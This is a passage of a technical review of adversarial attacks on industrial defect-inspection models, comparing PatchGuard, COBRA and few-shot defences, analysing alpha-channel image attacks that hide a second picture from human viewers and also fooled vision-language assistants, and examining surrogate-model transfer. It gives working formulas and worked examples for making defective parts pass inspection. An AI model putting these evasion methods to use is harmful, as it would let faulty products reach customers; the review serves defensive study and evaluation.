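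Hardening also makes a detector worse at telling good parts from defective ones in everyday use, when no one is attacking it. PatchGuard's AUROC without an attack is 88.1%, which means that it gives the good part a higher anomaly score than the defective one in about 12% of pairs, compared with about 1% for the ordinary PatchCore.

### COBRA and the size of the perturbation

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) describes COBRA, a method that also trains on artificial defects. COBRA creates them by applying at least two strong distortions to an image of a good part, such as rotating the image, shuffling its quarters or pasting one piece over another. Some distorted images still look like good parts, so COBRA keeps only those that a statistical model of good parts rates as sufficiently unlikely.

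COBRA uses a contrastive loss that pulls together the features of two lightly altered copies of an image and a perturbed copy, and pushes apart the features of a good image and its damaged version. Standard contrastive losses also push apart any two different images, including two good parts. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that separating good parts from each other is unnecessary and narrows the gap between good and defective ones. On MVTec AD, AUROC under attack was 58.7% with the standard loss, 68.2% with COBRA's loss, and 75.1% when the model also learned to classify images as good or damaged.

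COBRA's 75.1% was measured under a weaker attack than PatchGuard's 71.1%, one that could change each pixel by only 2 grey levels. Mirzaei and colleagues report that COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD fell to 56.1% at 4 levels and 34.2% at 8. PatchGuard reached 80.3% at 2 levels and 74.2% at 4, so it did better than COBRA at every perturbation size for which both have figures. The comparison somewhat favours PatchGuard, because its developers trained a new version for each size, whereas COBRA was not retrained for the larger ones.

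| Study | Main size in tests | Other sizes tested | PGD steps in tests | Size used for hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 8/255 | 2/255, 4/255 | 1,000 | Same as in the test |
| COBRA | 2/255 for product images | 1/255 to 8/255 | 1,000, from ten random starts | 4/255 in the main text, 2/255 in an appendix |
| Khan and Krawczyk | 8/255 | 2/255, 16/255 | 20 | Same as in the test |

All the sizes in the table use the maximum norm. Khan and Krawczyk also tested a limit of 64/255 under the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their defended detector still reached 93.6% on MVTec AD. This limit allows an attacker to change only 4,096 of the image's roughly 600,000 colour values by one grey level each, whereas a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 allows the attacker to change all of them by eight levels.

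A small perturbation is enough to make ordinary detectors fail. A perturbation of 2 grey levels, about the sensor noise in the earlier camera example, cut PatchCore's score on MVTec AD from 99.1% to 7.2% and ReContrast's from 99.5% to 6.1%. Without adversarial training, COBRA's own design fell from 95.2% to 5.8%.

Results also depend on the products. COBRA's score fell only from 75.2% before the attack to 73.8% after it on VisA, but from 82.4% to 56.8% on DAGM, a set of synthetic textures with defects.

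Mirzaei and colleagues report how many good parts COBRA wrongly rejects, which is closer to what an operator would notice. At a threshold that catches 95% of the defective parts in MVTec AD, it rejects 18.5% of the good ones without an attack and 36.8% under attack. The second figure assumes that someone resets the threshold to suit the attacked images. If a station kept its old threshold, more than 5% of the defective parts would get through, because the attack lowers their scores.

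### Detectors that learn from a handful of images

PatchGuard and COBRA need a full set of training images and a network trained from scratch. Khan and Krawczyk studied a detector that needs only one to eight photographs of good parts. It uses DINOv2, a large network pretrained on general images, without changing its weights. Like PatchCore, the detector scores each patch by its distance from the nearest features in a memory bank. The image's score is the average of the highest 1% of patch scores.

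This kind of detector is hard to attack with PGD because the nearest stored feature can suddenly switch as the image changes, which makes the gradient unreliable. Khan and Krawczyk solved this by training a small network, the DistanceProbe, to predict the distance from a patch's features. The attacker follows the gradient through the probe and DINOv2, and the real detector then scores the perturbed image. The probe is a surrogate for only the last step of the detector. The attacker still has the exact feature network and needs the factory's memory bank, because the probe is trained on distances to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an attacker could do with DINOv2 alone.

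The defence has two parts, PatchShift and the FeaturePurifier. PatchShift makes eight views of the image, seven of them shifted by random amounts of up to seven pixels in each direction, and takes the median of the scores at each position. DINOv2 always divides an image into the same grid of 14-by-14-pixel patches, and a perturbation computed for that grid loses strength when the image moves relative to it. The FeaturePurifier is a small network that learns from the few good photographs to turn disturbed features back into clean ones.

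With four photographs of each product, the AUROC figures in percent were as follows.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | No attack, with defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 97.5 | 25.8 | 97.7 | 76.2 |
| VisA | 91.2 | 24.9 | 89.5 | 61.8 |
| MPDD | 78.7 | 32.1 | 76.3 | 59.4 |

The defence reduces detection performance only slightly when there is no attack, which is its main advantage over PatchGuard and COBRA. It is less clear whether it resists attacks better. Khan and Krawczyk compare their 76.2% on MVTec AD with COBRA's 75.1%, and note that their perturbations were four times as large. But their attack used 20 steps, while Mirzaei and colleagues used 1,000. Khan and Krawczyk say they reran the earlier methods with 20 steps, yet the COBRA figures in their comparison are identical to the published ones. For PatchGuard, they obtained 92.7%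 without an attack and 68.3% with one, compared with the original 88.1% and 71.1%.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also do better. Khan and Krawczyk tested an attack that passes through both parts of the defence and averages the gradient over ten random shifts, a form of expectation over transformation. It lowered AUROC further, to 67.1% on MVTec AD and 55.4% on MPDD, but on VisA it was slightly less effective than the simpler attack.

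Used alone, PatchShift raised AUROC under attack from 25.8% to 53.7% on MVTec AD and from 24.9% to 46.5% on VisA. This indirectly suggests that a stored perturbation might also weaken at another station where the crop starts a few pixels further to the left. But the median and some additional smoothing also contributed to the improvement, so the effect of the shift itself is unknown.

### Attacks that miss the worst case

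A white-box test is supposed to find the most harmful perturbation within a given size limit. The attacker can also leave the image unchanged, so the detector's worst-case score can't be higher than its score without an attack. Yet under attack, PatchGuard's AUROC for the capsules in MVTec AD rose from 71.8% to 79.6%, and COBRA's AUROC for carpet rose from 60.7% to 84.9%. In both cases, the attack evidently missed more harmful perturbations. Replacing these two scores with the scores for no attack would lower the average under attack on MVTec AD by about half a point for PatchGuard and by 1.6 points for COBRA. More importantly, the same attack may also have missed the most harmful perturbations for products where the score did drop.

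One possible reason in PatchGuard's case is the goal of the attack. According to the appendix, the attack tries to reverse the score of every patch, making scratched patches look good and good patches look scratched, even within the same defective part. Suppose a scratch scores 0.9 and the metal around it 0.1, and the attack changes these to 0.3 and 0.6. The map of the defect is now wrong, but the image's score, which depends on the highest patch scores, only falls to 0.6, so the part may well still be rejected. An attacker who wants the part to pass would lower all the scores. Nafez and colleagues state that PatchGuard also resists an alternative attack that leaves the good patches of a defective part alone, but they give no figures.

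Khan and Krawczyk's attack also raises the average score of good patches and lowers that of defective ones, so it too may underestimate how easily someone could get a defective part through. This may partly explain why their undefended detector kept an AUROC of 25.8%, while PatchCore, which also uses a memory bank, fell to 3.9% in the PatchGuard experiments. The different feature network and the smaller number of steps may also have contributed. COBRA gives one score to the whole image, so its result for carpet must have another cause.

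### Fifteen products are not fifteen imaging setups

MVTec AD contains 15 kinds of object and texture, and attack studies usually report the average over all of them. Each kind has its own training images, and researchers usually train a separate detector, or fill a separate memory bank, for each. They then compute a new perturbation for each test image. A perturbation made for a photograph of a screw is never tested on a photograph of a cable, or even on the same screw under another lamp. The average therefore combines 15 tests in which the source and target setups are the same, so it doesn't measure whether attacks carry over to different conditions.

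Results for individual products show that some are easier to attack than others. Under attack, PatchGuard kept an AUROC of 90.6% on toothbrushes but fell to 43.2% on carpet. On MPDD, it kept 86.2% on metal plates but only 42.8% on tubes. These differences could come from the material, the type of defect, the number of images or how the datasets' creators photographed the products, and the tests can't separate these causes.

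Neither PatchGuard nor COBRA tests a perturbation, in the main text or the appendices, on another dataset, camera or lighting condition, or on a model other than the one it was made for. Nafez and colleagues try several network designs, but they attack each version directly. In one experiment with everyday images, Mirzaei and colleagues take normal images from one dataset and anomalies from another, but they attack both on the same detector, so this isn't a transfer test either. They also report a "black-box" attack, which left COBRA at 83.4% on MVTec AD. The method they cite for it queries the victim model repeatedly and needs no surrogate, so it measures what an attacker can learn from that model's outputs. In their main experiments, Khan and Krawczyk also compute each perturbation for the image and feature network on which they test it, and they leave physical-world perturbations to future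 work.

White-box results do set a limit on transfer, although only under narrow conditions. Let s(x) be the anomaly score of a defective part, and let δ_t be a perturbation of size ε or less that an attacker computed elsewhere. Then

s(x + δ_t) ≥ min s(x + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

because δ_t is one of the perturbations over which the minimum runs. If a white-box attack really found that minimum for every defective part, and the corresponding maximum for every good one, no transferred perturbation of the same size could push AUROC any lower on those images and that model. The results for capsules and carpet show that the attacks don't always find it. The limit also applies only to the images in the test. Under a lamp that the dataset doesn't include, PatchGuard could fall below 71.1% without any attack.

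The limit for an undefended detector is so low that it offers almost no protection. PatchCore's 3.9% shows that harmful perturbations exist for nearly every test image, but not how likely an attacker is to find one using photographs from a different station.

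## The alpha-channel study of screws, welds, circuit boards and steel

*Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters image files of screws, welds, circuit boards and steel surfaces. It concludes that the attack "can systematically impair detection performance across defect categories, devices, and backgrounds". If the experiments supported that conclusion, they would be strong evidence that attacks carry over from one imaging setup to another.

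Unlike the PGD perturbations in the previous section, the alpha-channel attack relies on software that mishandles image files, so the model receives a different picture from the one a person sees when they open the file.

### Two pictures in one file

Some image formats, such as PNG, can store a fourth number for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This number, called alpha, sets how opaque the pixel is, from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). Web designers use it to lay a logo over a coloured page. When a program displays such a file, it mixes each pixel with the colour of the window behind it. For a grey pixel with stored brightness m and opacity α, in a window of brightness b, a person sees

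e = α·m + (1 − α)·b

where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Many image-recognition programs skip the mixing. They discard alpha and pass the stored brightness m to the model. An attacker can therefore put the picture meant for the model in the colour channels and choose alpha so that a person sees something else. In a white window, b is 1 and the relation becomes e = 1 − α(1 − m), which gives

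α = (1 − e) / (1 − m)

or one minus the image for the eye, divided by one minus the image for the model.

Suppose the model should receive 0.2 at one pixel and a person should see 0.6. Alpha is then (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. In a white window, the pixel appears as 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, as intended. In a mid-grey window (0.5), it appears as 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, and in a black one as 0.10. The disguise therefore depends on the background of the viewing window. This is unrelated to the background in an inspection photograph, which is the tray, clamp or conveyor behind the part.

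Alpha can't be larger than 1, so the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. Where the hidden picture is brighter, alpha stops at 1 and the hidden picture becomes visible. The method also works only in grey parts of an image, because a single alpha value acts on red, green and blue together and can't turn one colour into another. This colour limit gives little protection to factories with monochrome cameras, whose images are entirely grey.

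A grey window can also expose the hidden picture. If the visible picture has a brightness of 0.6 everywhere, a mid-grey window shows 0.30 where the hidden value is 0 and 0.50 where it is 0.5, so an outline of the hidden picture appears. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) recommends keeping the hidden picture's brightness below 0.2. In this example, that reduces the outline's contrast from 0.20 to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The paper's pseudocode swaps the two brightness ranges, which would push alpha above 1, so anyone repeating the work should follow the formulas.

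### Software that ignores transparency

The idea predates both papers. McKee and Noever (2024), in *Transparency Attacks*, hid one greyscale picture behind another and got wrong answers from a range of systems, including the object detector YOLOv5 and the image reader in ChatGPT. They found the alpha values by repeated small corrections, which the formula above makes unnecessary. They warned that the two pictures must roughly match in tone, that this often takes manual tuning, and that an image viewer with the opposite colour theme exposes the hidden picture. A follow-up, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), reports sixteen affected systems, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the attack to video.

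Xia and Chen looked for the cause in the code of 80 open-source vision models and tested 20 commercial cloud services. Of these 100 systems, 98 dropped the alpha channel. The two exceptions, Google Bard and Google Cloud Vision, blended the picture with a solid background. OpenCV, a widely used image library, drops alpha by default when it reads a file. Two other libraries, TensorFlow I/O and Pillow, can read all four channels, but most programmers who use them keep only the first three.

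The attack images fooled all 98 systems every time, but this 100% success rate isn't comparable with that of a PGD attack. When a service reports a husky in a file that looks like a cat to a person, it has correctly recognised the husky in the colour channels. The result confirms how the software reads files and doesn't reveal a weakness in the networks. The 80 open-source models also aren't 80 independent tests, because they read their files through a handful of libraries. Their training data consisted of everyday photographs, faces, street scenes and handwritten digits, so the survey doesn't show how common the fault is in factories.

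Xia and Chen suggest checking how any system handles alpha by giving it a fully transparent image whose stored colour is red. A system that answers "red" drops alpha, and one that answers "white" or "black" blends the image with a background of that colour. An inspection model doesn't name colours, but an engineer can load the same file and look at the pixel values that reach the model.

### Screws for the eye, cats for the model

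Jiang and colleagues used a photograph of a screw thread as the visible picture and a cat as the hidden one. The cat replaces the screw in all three colour channels, so the model's input changes completely, with no limit on the size of the change such as the 8 grey levels in the PatchGuard tests. Their formal definition describes a different attack, in which a small perturbation changes only the alpha channel. If the software drops alpha, the model then receives the original screw photograph.

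In their main detection experiment, the team added altered images to the training data of a YOLO object detector. They describe mixing "adversarial images with normal images at a ratio of 8:2", which, taken literally, means four out of five training images were altered. In those images, the detector would be learning from cats where a person checking the files would see screws.

Their comparison of attacks on YOLO gives these drops in mAP:

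| Attack | How it works | Drop in mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha channel | Hides another picture behind the visible one | 14.6 |
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | Takes one large step along the sign of the gradient | 15.2 |
| Boundary attack | Starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original through repeated queries | 25.3 |

The alpha attack did the least harm of the three, although Jiang and colleagues write elsewhere that it causes a "systemic collapse" that ordinary pixel perturbations do not. They also write that mAP fell to 25.3% under the boundary attack, whereas their table gives 25.3% as the size of the drop. The table must be right, because they call the boundary attack the most harmful, and a remaining mAP of 25.3% would make it the least harmful. They don't give the starting mAP for this comparison or state whether the attacks other than alpha altered training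 or test images.

If four-fifths of the training images really showed cats, a drop of 14.6% is surprisingly small. It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the cats and how much from having fewer usable images of screws. Training a detector on only the normal fifth of the images would show how much each contributes.

*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), an independent study by researchers in Norway and Finland, found that altered training images had little effect on accuracy, even when they made up more than half of the samples in a class. Wrong labels were much more harmful and could cause serious errors in judging the size and criticality of defects with less than 12% of the training data affected. The alpha attack probably counts as wrong labelling, because a cat labelled as a damaged screw is effectively a mislabelled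 image. The two studies used different data and attacks, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable.

Jiang and colleagues also tested ordinary pixel perturbations on four types of steel defect: crazing, inclusions, rolled-in scale and scratches. The largest perturbation, 0.20 (51 grey levels), lowered the average mAP at a required overlap of 0.5 from 0.825 to 0.675. This loss is modest for such a large perturbation, given that 2 grey levels almost completely reversed PatchCore's ranking. The two results come from different models and use different scores, but the attack on the steel images may also have been weak, and the paper doesn't name the method. This experiment doesn't involve the alpha channel, so it can't support the claim about it.

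The clearest sign that one file can deceive several systems comes from a test of systems that describe images, not inspection systems. Jiang and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o, Kimi and DeepSeek-VL2 an image of a screw and five altered versions, each with a different hidden picture. All three systems described a dog in the first altered image, a mushroom in the third, a bird in the fourth and a forest in the fifth. For the second, two described a fish and one a butterfly. Jiang and colleagues call this hallucination, but such close agreement suggests that the systems were accurately describing the hidden pictures. Some of the accompanying scores must be wrong, because Kimi's two text scores for the fifth altered image are identical to those for the unaltered screw, although it described a forest.

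### What the figures for welds, boards and steel measure

The claim about defect categories, devices and backgrounds rests on a later set of tests with welds, circuit boards and cracked metal surfaces. For each product, Jiang and colleagues use two measures to compare the picture the model receives with the picture a person sees in a white window. The histogram overlap compares how many pixels have each level of brightness, and runs from 1 for identical distributions to 0 for distributions with no level in common. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The last column gives its square root, a typical difference per pixel, in grey levels.

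| Product | Histogram overlap | Mean squared error | Typical difference (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welds | 0.0724 | 0.0786 | 71 |
| Circuit boards | Near zero | 0.0646 | 65 |
| Steel surfaces | 0.0000 | 0.1990 | 114 |

All these figures compare two views of the same file. They can be calculated without running an inspection model, so they would be the same whether the model found every defect or none. The pixel from the earlier example contributes (0.6 − 0.2)², or 0.16, to the mean squared error. If its visible value were 0.8, it would contribute 0.36. The high figure for steel may therefore only mean that the steel photographs were brighter or the hidden pictures darker. Jiang and colleagues take it as a sign that defects with complex textures are especially sensitive to the attack, but the figure doesn't support that conclusion.

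The overlap figures have a similar problem. An attacker wants the brightness ranges of the visible and hidden pictures not to overlap at all, because otherwise the hidden one can show through. The overlap was about 7% for the welds, and Xia and Chen found that the outline of a hidden dog was already visible at 5%. The weld images may therefore have been the least convincing to a person, although they could still have deceived a model completely.

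Mean squared error is also a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing. Jiang and colleagues treat an error of 0.0786 as evidence that the model's input shows different content from what a person sees. Xia and Chen measured errors of up to 0.08 between the same file displayed in white and grey windows, and concluded that a person would see the same content in both. Both interpretations can be right, because darkening a picture can produce as large an error as replacing it.

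The paper describes blurred detection outlines on welds, completely wrong predictions on circuit boards and unrelated labels on steel, but it gives no mAP, false negative rate or error count for these products. The images for each product show altered samples, a brightness histogram and a map of pixel differences, but no detector output.

The evidence for "devices, and backgrounds" is weaker still. For the tests on welds, boards and steel, the study doesn't identify the camera, lens, lamp or fixture, and it reports no results for different ones. Even if each product was photographed with a different camera, the tests couldn't separate the effect of the camera from that of the product. The experiments show that the team could build two-picture files from photographs of several products, which already follows from the formula because it has no term for the product.

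### The earlier study of screw threads

Five months earlier, the same research group had reported a much larger effect. In *An Integrated and Robust Vision System*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) built an inspection station for screw threads and a detector called SLF-YOLO. The detector failed almost completely under their alpha attack. Its mAP at a required overlap of 0.5 fell to 0.027, and its recall, the share of real defects it found, fell to 12.8%. The paper reports the mAP without an attack as 0.969 in one table and 0.813 in another, although the scores under attack are the same in both.

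Their formula for the attack differs from the one in the later paper:

x_adv = (1 − α)·x + α·δ

Here x is the original image, δ is a perturbation, and both α and the size of δ typically stay below 0.1. With these limits, no pixel can change by more than 0.11, or 28 grey levels. But in one attacked image shown in the paper, the mean squared error between what the model receives and what a person sees is 0.2054, a typical difference of about 116 grey levels. The formula can't produce a difference that large, so the tests probably also replaced the whole picture. This would explain the collapse, because the replacement picture wouldn't contain the scratch the detector was supposed to find.

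The station had two cameras, which makes this study more relevant to transfer than the 2026 one. A camera with a fisheye lens and a ring of LEDs photographed threads inside holes, and a high-definition camera with a flat LED panel photographed threads on the outside of screws. Fu and colleagues could have compared the attack across the two setups, but they report only combined results. They list tests in several factories and robustness across devices as future work. Their data aren't public, so other researchers can't split the results by camera.

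### Transfer through shared software

Even so, the conclusion of Jiang and colleagues may be partly right, for reasons that don't depend on their measurements. A new lamp can weaken an ordinary perturbation, but the alpha attack avoids this because the photograph of the part never reaches the model. If two factories open files with the same OpenCV function, the same file should produce the same hidden picture in both, even if their cameras, lamps and networks differ. A supplier who installs one file-reading program at 200 stations would put the fault in all of them. For a fault in file reading, the survey of 98 systems and the matching descriptions from three image readers are better evidence than the figures for welds and steel.

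These attacks require an inspection system that accepts files with an alpha channel and mishandles them. A station isn't exposed if it passes pixel values straight from the camera to the model, because it opens no image file, or if it stores its images as JPG, which has no alpha channel. Neither study of industrial parts counts how many stations are exposed. Fu and colleagues state that most industrial models read all four channels without removing alpha, but they give no survey to support this, and it contradicts the later paper's explanation that models ignore alpha.

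An attacker with write access could more easily swap in a picture of a good part, but an alpha image still matches the defective part when an auditor opens it in a window with a white background. An alpha image could also deceive people who label training images in a web browser, because they would see a screw while the training program reads a cat.

Delivering the hidden picture doesn't guarantee that a defective part passes. An object detector trained to find scratches would probably draw no boxes on a picture of a cat, so the part might pass. An anomaly detector should give the cat a very high score and reject the part. To get past it, the hidden picture would have to look like a good part photographed at the victim's own station. But the hidden picture's brightness is capped at 0.2, so it would resemble a badly underexposed photograph, which could itself raise the anomaly score. The attack's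 success therefore depends on the imaging setup, even if the file-reading fault doesn't.

Lighting also affects the visible image. In dark-field images, most of the metal is nearly black, which leaves little room for an even darker image behind it. An attacker could lighten the visible image, but an operator used to black metal might notice.

### Detecting or refusing transparent files

Jiang and colleagues propose a detector that reconstructs what the model sees and what a person sees in each file. It adds the mean squared error between the two views to one minus their histogram overlap, and flags the file if the sum reaches 0.406. In one passage, they report that the detector caught every attack without a false alarm. But in their larger test, with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered images, it missed 4.6% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the normal images.

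The study also reports an AUROC of 0.998, which can't be correct if these error rates are. It uses the threshold that maximizes the gap between the share of attacks caught and the false-alarm rate, and that gap is 95.4% minus 3.2%, or 0.922. If no threshold gives a wider gap, AUROC can't exceed 1 − (1 − 0.922)²/2, or 0.997. The discrepancy is small and makes no practical difference.

The false alarms are less worrying for a factory than they look, because ordinary camera photographs have no transparent areas. If every pixel is opaque, the two views are identical and the score is exactly zero, so the 32 normal images that triggered alarms must have contained some transparency.

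Xia and Chen use a similar method but compare the image the model receives with 256 viewing backgrounds, from black to white. They flag a file if the overlap falls below 5% for any background, and this rule correctly sorted 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered images. They argue that an attacker can't evade this rule, because more overlap would make the hidden picture visible.

That argument holds when the two pictures differ everywhere, but a defect may cover only a small part of an image. Suppose a bright scratch with a value of 0.6 covers 1% of a metal surface with a value of 0.2. An attacker could store 0.2 in the scratched area with an alpha of 0.5 and leave the rest of the image opaque. The model would receive an image of unbroken metal, while a person viewing the image in a white window would see the scratch. The overlap would be 99% and the mean squared error 0.0016, so both detectors would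 miss the change.

A simpler rule that also catches this case is for the inspection software to refuse any file in which alpha is below 1 at any pixel, since camera photographs have no transparent areas. If the software has to accept such files, it can blend each one with a fixed background on arrival and use only the blended copy for the model, the operator's screen and the archive. Blending only the model's copy isn't enough, because the operator's window may have a different background. For example, a stored value of 0.33 with an alpha of 0.6 again becomes 0.2 when blended with black for the model and 0.6 when displayed in a white window.

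Fu and colleagues recommend removing or masking the alpha channel before detection. That would help a model that takes alpha as a fourth input. But the attack is possible on the 98 systems in Xia and Chen's survey because they remove alpha without checking it.

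## When attacker and victim train on different data

An attacker who can't copy a factory's model has to train a surrogate, and will rarely have the factory's images to train it on. A supplier who wants cracked brackets to pass inspection might photograph brackets in their own workshop, with a different camera and lamp, train a model on those photographs, and use it to compute perturbations. Whether the perturbations also fool the factory's model is a question of model-side transfer. The relevant experiments use web photographs, medical scans, satellite images and video frames of faces, but none uses factory images.

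### Eight combinations of surrogate and victim

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) say they wanted to test commercial models through their public interfaces but did not know what data the companies had trained them on. They then built a testbed, DUMB, in which surrogate and victim can match or differ in the source of their training images, in architecture, and in class balance, meaning how the training images divide between the classes. These three factors give eight cases.

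| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Model pairs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 24 |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 72 |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 48 |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 144 |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 24 |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 72 |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 48 |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 144 |

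Each model tells bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, the team collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures by software and by hand, and kept 5,000 images per class, 3,500 of them for training. To vary the balance, they used all 3,500 training images of one class and 3,500, 2,334, 1,500 or 875 of the other, which then made up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the total. Two sources, four balance levels and three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) give 24 models per task.

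Each of the 24 models served as the surrogate for attacks on all 24, including itself. Seven computed attacks, including PGD and FGSM, account for 12,096 tests. Six simple image edits, such as blurring or adding a black square, bring the total to 12,960.

The perturbations could be large. The team tuned most of the computed attacks over sizes up to 0.30, or about 77 grey levels, as long as the images kept an average structural similarity of at least 0.4 (identical images score 1). In the cat and dog examples, PGD used 56 grey levels and TIFGSM, a variant designed for transfer, used 71. Changes of that size would be obvious on a smooth metal surface.

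### Changing only the source of the images

Comparing C2 with C6 is a fairer test of the effect of the data source than comparing C1 with C5, because surrogate and victim are separate models in both C2 and C6. In C1, the victim is the surrogate itself, so the attacker has its exact weights. In C5, the victim is a separately trained model, and attacks would probably lose some strength even if both models had learned from the same images.

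Alecci and colleagues show the success rates for each case in bar charts without stating the values. They report that attacks worked much better in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the architecture matched, and almost failed in the other four cases, including C8, where nothing matched. In the task with men and women, TIFGSM fooled nearly every model it was tested on in four of the eight cases. If those were the four with matching architectures, as the pattern suggests, then taking the training images from a different search engine barely weakened this attack.

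Alecci and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a different data source can weaken an attack. Their direct test doesn't establish this, because it compares only mismatched sources. It sets attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims against the reverse, for models trained at the 20% balance level. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained victims did better, but those victims were also less accurate without an attack. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, were 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 for the Bing-trained victims. For cats and dogs, the distributions of success rates almost overlapped, yet the paper reports the statistically significant difference for that task, which may be a mistake.

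The victim's ordinary errors may also have inflated the attack's measured success when the training data differed. The team attacked only images that "the model" had classified correctly, which seems to mean the surrogate. A victim trained on other data would have misclassified some of those images without any perturbation, and the test would have counted these errors as successful attacks.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applies the same scheme to five models that detect manipulated faces, and does give figures. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the models got wrong, with perturbations of up to 9 grey levels and matching class balance throughout.

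| Case | PGD | FGSM | FPBA, designed for fake-image detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (everything the same) | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| C3 (other architecture) | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| C5 (other dataset) | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| C7 (both) | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

All surrogates and victims here were trained on the same dataset, FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from another, Celeb-DF-V2, so C5 and C7 don't mean what they mean in the original testbed. In C5, the attacker has the victim's exact weights and computes a new perturbation for each unfamiliar image, so it's surprising that PGD fell from 99.6% to 65.1%. One possible explanation is that the attack reversed the detector's answers, whether right or wrong. A detector that was right about 65 of 100 unfamiliar faces would then get those 65 wrong. The figures also include faces the detectors misjudged before the attack, and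 random guessing would give 50%. They can't show how much an attacker loses by training on different data.

### Why rare defects may be easier to hide

In the DUMB testbed, the clearest effect of training data came from class balance. When men made up 20% of the victim's training images, TIFGSM reliably made the victim mistake men for women, whatever the balance of the surrogate's training data, but making it mistake women for men was extremely difficult. In an example with cats and dogs, images of the rarer class also needed smaller perturbations to be misclassified.

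Part of the reason is that a classifier learns how common each class is. If p is the probability that an image shows the rarer class, then in an idealised classifier

ln(p / (1 − p)) = evidence from the image + ln(n_rare / n_common)

where n_rare and n_common are the numbers of training images. With equal numbers, the last term is zero. With 875 and 3,500, it is −1.39. An image that a balanced model would assign to the rarer class with a probability of 90% has evidence of 2.20, so the unbalanced model arrives at 0.81, or 69%. The attacker has a much shorter way to go to get below 50%.

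Defects are usually the rare class on a production line, so hiding a defect is easier than making a good part look defective. If the training set contained 1 defective part for every 99 good ones, the last term would be −4.60 and the probability for the same image would fall to 8%, so the model would miss the defect even without an attack. An engineer could correct for this by lowering the threshold, which in the idealised case also restores the lost margin against an attacker. But a model trained on only a few cracks may recognise them poorly, and changing the threshold doesn't fix that.

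The testbed can't separate the effect of class imbalance from that of a smaller training set, because reducing one class from 3,500 images to 875 also shrinks the training set from 7,000 to 4,375. It also doesn't cover anomaly detectors, which have no defect class and so can't have this imbalance.

If the result holds for factories, a supplier who wants to hide defects doesn't need to know how many defects the factory's training data contained. They could scratch a few hundred brackets on purpose and train the surrogate on a balanced set.

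### Medical scans and shared pre-training

Medical images are closer to inspection images than web photographs are, because they are taken under standard procedures and the sign of disease may occupy a small part of an otherwise ordinary image. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) tested transfer in three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, classifying diseases in chest X-rays, and detecting metastatic breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They varied the networks' training and validation images, architecture and starting weights, and chose perturbations that transferred as well as possible while remaining hard to see.

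Attacks became considerably weaker when the surrogate and victim models were trained on different images, and weaker still when their architectures also differed. This is better evidence that training data affects transfer than the comparison of Bing and Google, because their image collections are probably very similar.

The starting weights had a strong effect in the opposite direction. Many developers start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own images. When both attacker and victim did this, attacks could transfer much better than between networks that started from random weights, even across architectures. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that such networks remain similar because both retain what they learned from ImageNet. The more pre-training improved accuracy on a task, the more it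 improved transfer. This is a concern for inspection because pre-training helps most when a developer has few images, and images of defects are scarce.

Shared pre-training may also explain why attacks in the DUMB testbed worked well whenever the architecture matched. The team fine-tuned its networks, which normally means starting from published weights. A ResNet18 trained on Bing images and another trained on Google images would then have started from the same weights, which could partly account for the apparent benefit of knowing the architecture.

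With some inspection models, the attacker's and factory's copies share even more. PatchCore uses its downloadable feature network without fine-tuning, so different training images affect only the memory bank. In a simplified example with two features, the attacker's own photographs of good metal give the point (0, 0), and a scratch in the factory's image lies at (6, 0). The attacker computes a perturbation that moves the scratch to (2, 0), which reduces its distance from the attacker's good metal from 6 to 2. The factory's good metal has a slightly different surface finish and lies at (1, 2). The same perturbation reduces the distance in the factory's detector from 5.4 to 2.2, which is below the threshold of 3, so the scratched part passes.

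If the factory's good metal were at (6, 5) instead, the attack would increase the distance from 5 to 6.4, making the scratch more conspicuous. Different training data can therefore weaken the attack slightly or defeat it completely, depending on where the good parts lie in the feature space. None of these studies tests this on an anomaly detector.

### How a change of architecture can hide a change of data

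An experiment that changes the training data and the architecture together may reveal nothing about the effect of the data. Results from satellite and aerial images show why. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models that compare two images of the same place and mark what has changed, for example from farmland to buildings. They used ten steps of PGD with a limit of 2 grey levels, and measured success as the percentage by which an attack reduced a model's F-score. A fall from 75 to 15, for example, is 80% success.

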